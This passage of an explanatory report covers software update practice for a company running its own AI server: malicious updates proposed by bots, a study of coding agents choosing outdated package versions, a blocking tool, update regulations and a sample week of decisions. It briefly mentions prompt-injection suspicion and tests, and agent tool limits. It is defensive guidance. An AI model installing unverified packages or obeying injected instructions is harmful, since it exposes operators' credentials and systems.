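### Updates by bots and coding agents

Tools like Dependabot and Renovate remove the tedious part of updating, but they propose malicious versions as readily as clean ones. After the attack on Trivy in March, both tools proposed updates to malicious commits and developers accepted them, according to Varun Sharma of StepSecurity, quoted by ReversingLabs. The affected builds pinned exact commit IDs, as security guides recommend, but the commits were malicious, so the builds leaked secrets each time they ran. A bot should therefore observe the cooldown, and its proposals should be tested without access to real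 credentials before a person accepts them.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, create a different problem. They often choose package versions from memory, and their memory ends when their training data does. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 programming tasks that didn't mention any packages and repeated each task three times. They counted how often an agent's choice excluded the newest release:

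| Ecosystem | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The agents did well when they used an installer that looks up the newest version, as they usually did for Python. GitHub Actions has no such installer, and both agents wrote old versions there every time. The overall rates are therefore worse than someone who maintains a Python server should expect, except in the automated builds that produce the server's images.

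YUL, the paper's tool, checks each version before the agent can save it. If the version is old or the package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and names the newest release. With YUL installed, Claude ended on the newest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first chosen an old one, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. DeepSeek sometimes suspected that YUL's message was a prompt injection, which is understandable because an instruction to install an unfamiliar version could well come from an attacker.

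Sharma and colleagues measured the age of the versions but did not check whether the old ones had known flaws, and some were deliberate choices for compatibility. A rule that always requires the newest release also defeats a cooldown. While the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 was on PyPI, a tool with this rule would have rejected the clean 1.106.5 and recommended 1.107.0.

A better rule would accept the newest version that has passed the cooldown and has no known reachable flaw. Sharma and colleagues mention another tool that comes closer to this rule. It blocks misspelled, nonexistent and known-vulnerable packages but accepts older versions without known flaws, and it caught 10 of 11 attacks in its developers' tests. Whatever the rule, an agent that installs packages should work on a machine without production credentials, because a malicious package may run before anyone reviews the agent's work.

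### Official guidance and whom it binds

Most official guidance on updates doesn't legally bind a private company that runs AI for its own staff. The US standards institute NIST writes its patch management guide, Special Publication 800-40 (last revised in 2022), for federal agencies, and companies can follow it voluntarily. The guide treats patching as ordinary preventive maintenance and recommends separate plans for routine updates, emergency updates, temporary protection when a patch has to wait, and systems that can't be patched. CISA's directive with the three-day deadline is compulsory, but only for US federal civilian agencies.

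The advice closest to the example company's situation is *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency published in 2024 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The document, which is also not legally binding, is for organisations that run AI systems somebody else developed. It advises them to fully evaluate a new model version's accuracy, performance and security before putting it into service.

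The EU's Cyber Resilience Act mainly binds manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Their duty to report flaws under active attack took effect in September 2026, and ReversingLabs describes the requirements as live. A manufacturer must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about such attacks and a fuller report within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users, which should help operators who now find out by chance or from newsletters.

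Most of the Act's other duties begin in December 2027. Manufacturers will have to provide security updates free and, where technically feasible, separately from new features. That would make it harder to bury a fix among six unrelated changes, as Ollama did in version 0.17.1. Manufacturers will also need a bill of materials, but it only has to cover top-level dependencies and doesn't have to be published.

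The Act exempts open-source software that is not supplied commercially, and imposes lighter duties on foundations that support open-source projects. The example company has no duties under the Act unless it sells a product containing its AI system. Operators in sectors such as energy and healthcare may have separate obligations under the EU's NIS2 directive, which covers how they manage security risks, including those from suppliers.

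### One week on the example server

Suppose the example company faces three decisions in the week of 7 September 2026, about a vLLM flaw, a new model and a LiteLLM release. The flaw and the model are invented, but the release is real.

On Monday, an advisory reports that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the way vLLM opens images from links. The company's model accepts images, so any employee, or anyone with a stolen employee login, could exploit the flaw. Because strangers can't connect to the server, the company has some time to respond, but less than a week.

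According to the advisory, turning off image input blocks the attack, so the administrator turns it off within the hour and searches the logs for connections that vLLM should not have made. The fixed version needs a newer GPU driver and a reboot. The administrator confirms the flaw by reading the report of the researcher who found it, exempts this one version from the cooldown, and tests it on Monday night. On Tuesday evening, the company installs it and turns image input back on. If the flaw had been in the handling of ordinary text, no setting could have blocked the attack, and the company should have installed the fix on Monday evening, even if that meant several hours without the chat page.

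On Tuesday the administrator also notices LiteLLM 1.100.0. No advisory affects the company's current version, so the update can wait. According to LiteLLM's release notes, *v1.100.0*, a query for spending records now returns at most the 10,000 most recent entries. The company's monthly cost report relies on that query and would have shown totals that were too low, so somebody has to adapt the report before the update.

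According to the same notes, LiteLLM now enforces limits on the tools a team's AI agents may use, after ignoring those limits in some cases. The example company has no such agents. For a company that relied on the limits to keep agents away from sensitive tools, the update would fix a reachable flaw, and the company should install it much sooner or withdraw the tools until it can.

On Wednesday, LiteLLM releases 1.100.1 to fix the memory fault. The company skips 1.100.0 and waits until 16 September, when 1.100.1 is a week old. It then tests 1.100.1 on a copy, including with one paid service switched off, and lets ten volunteers use it before moving everyone else.

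On Friday, the model's publisher releases a new version with better benchmark scores. The old model still works and only answers questions in a chat window, so the update can wait. The company downloads the new files at a fixed commit ID, compares the chat template with the old one and plans a test for October. It will test the exact quantized copy it intends to run and count the answers that get worse as well as those that improve.

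The company has a practical reason not to start earlier, because the vLLM update may itself have changed some answers. The administrator first runs the company's test questions through the old model on the new vLLM and saves the results. Without them, nobody could tell whether the new model or the new vLLM had caused a change. If the company wanted the model to read incoming email starting in October, the injection tests would become urgent, and the company should postpone the email feature until they are finished.
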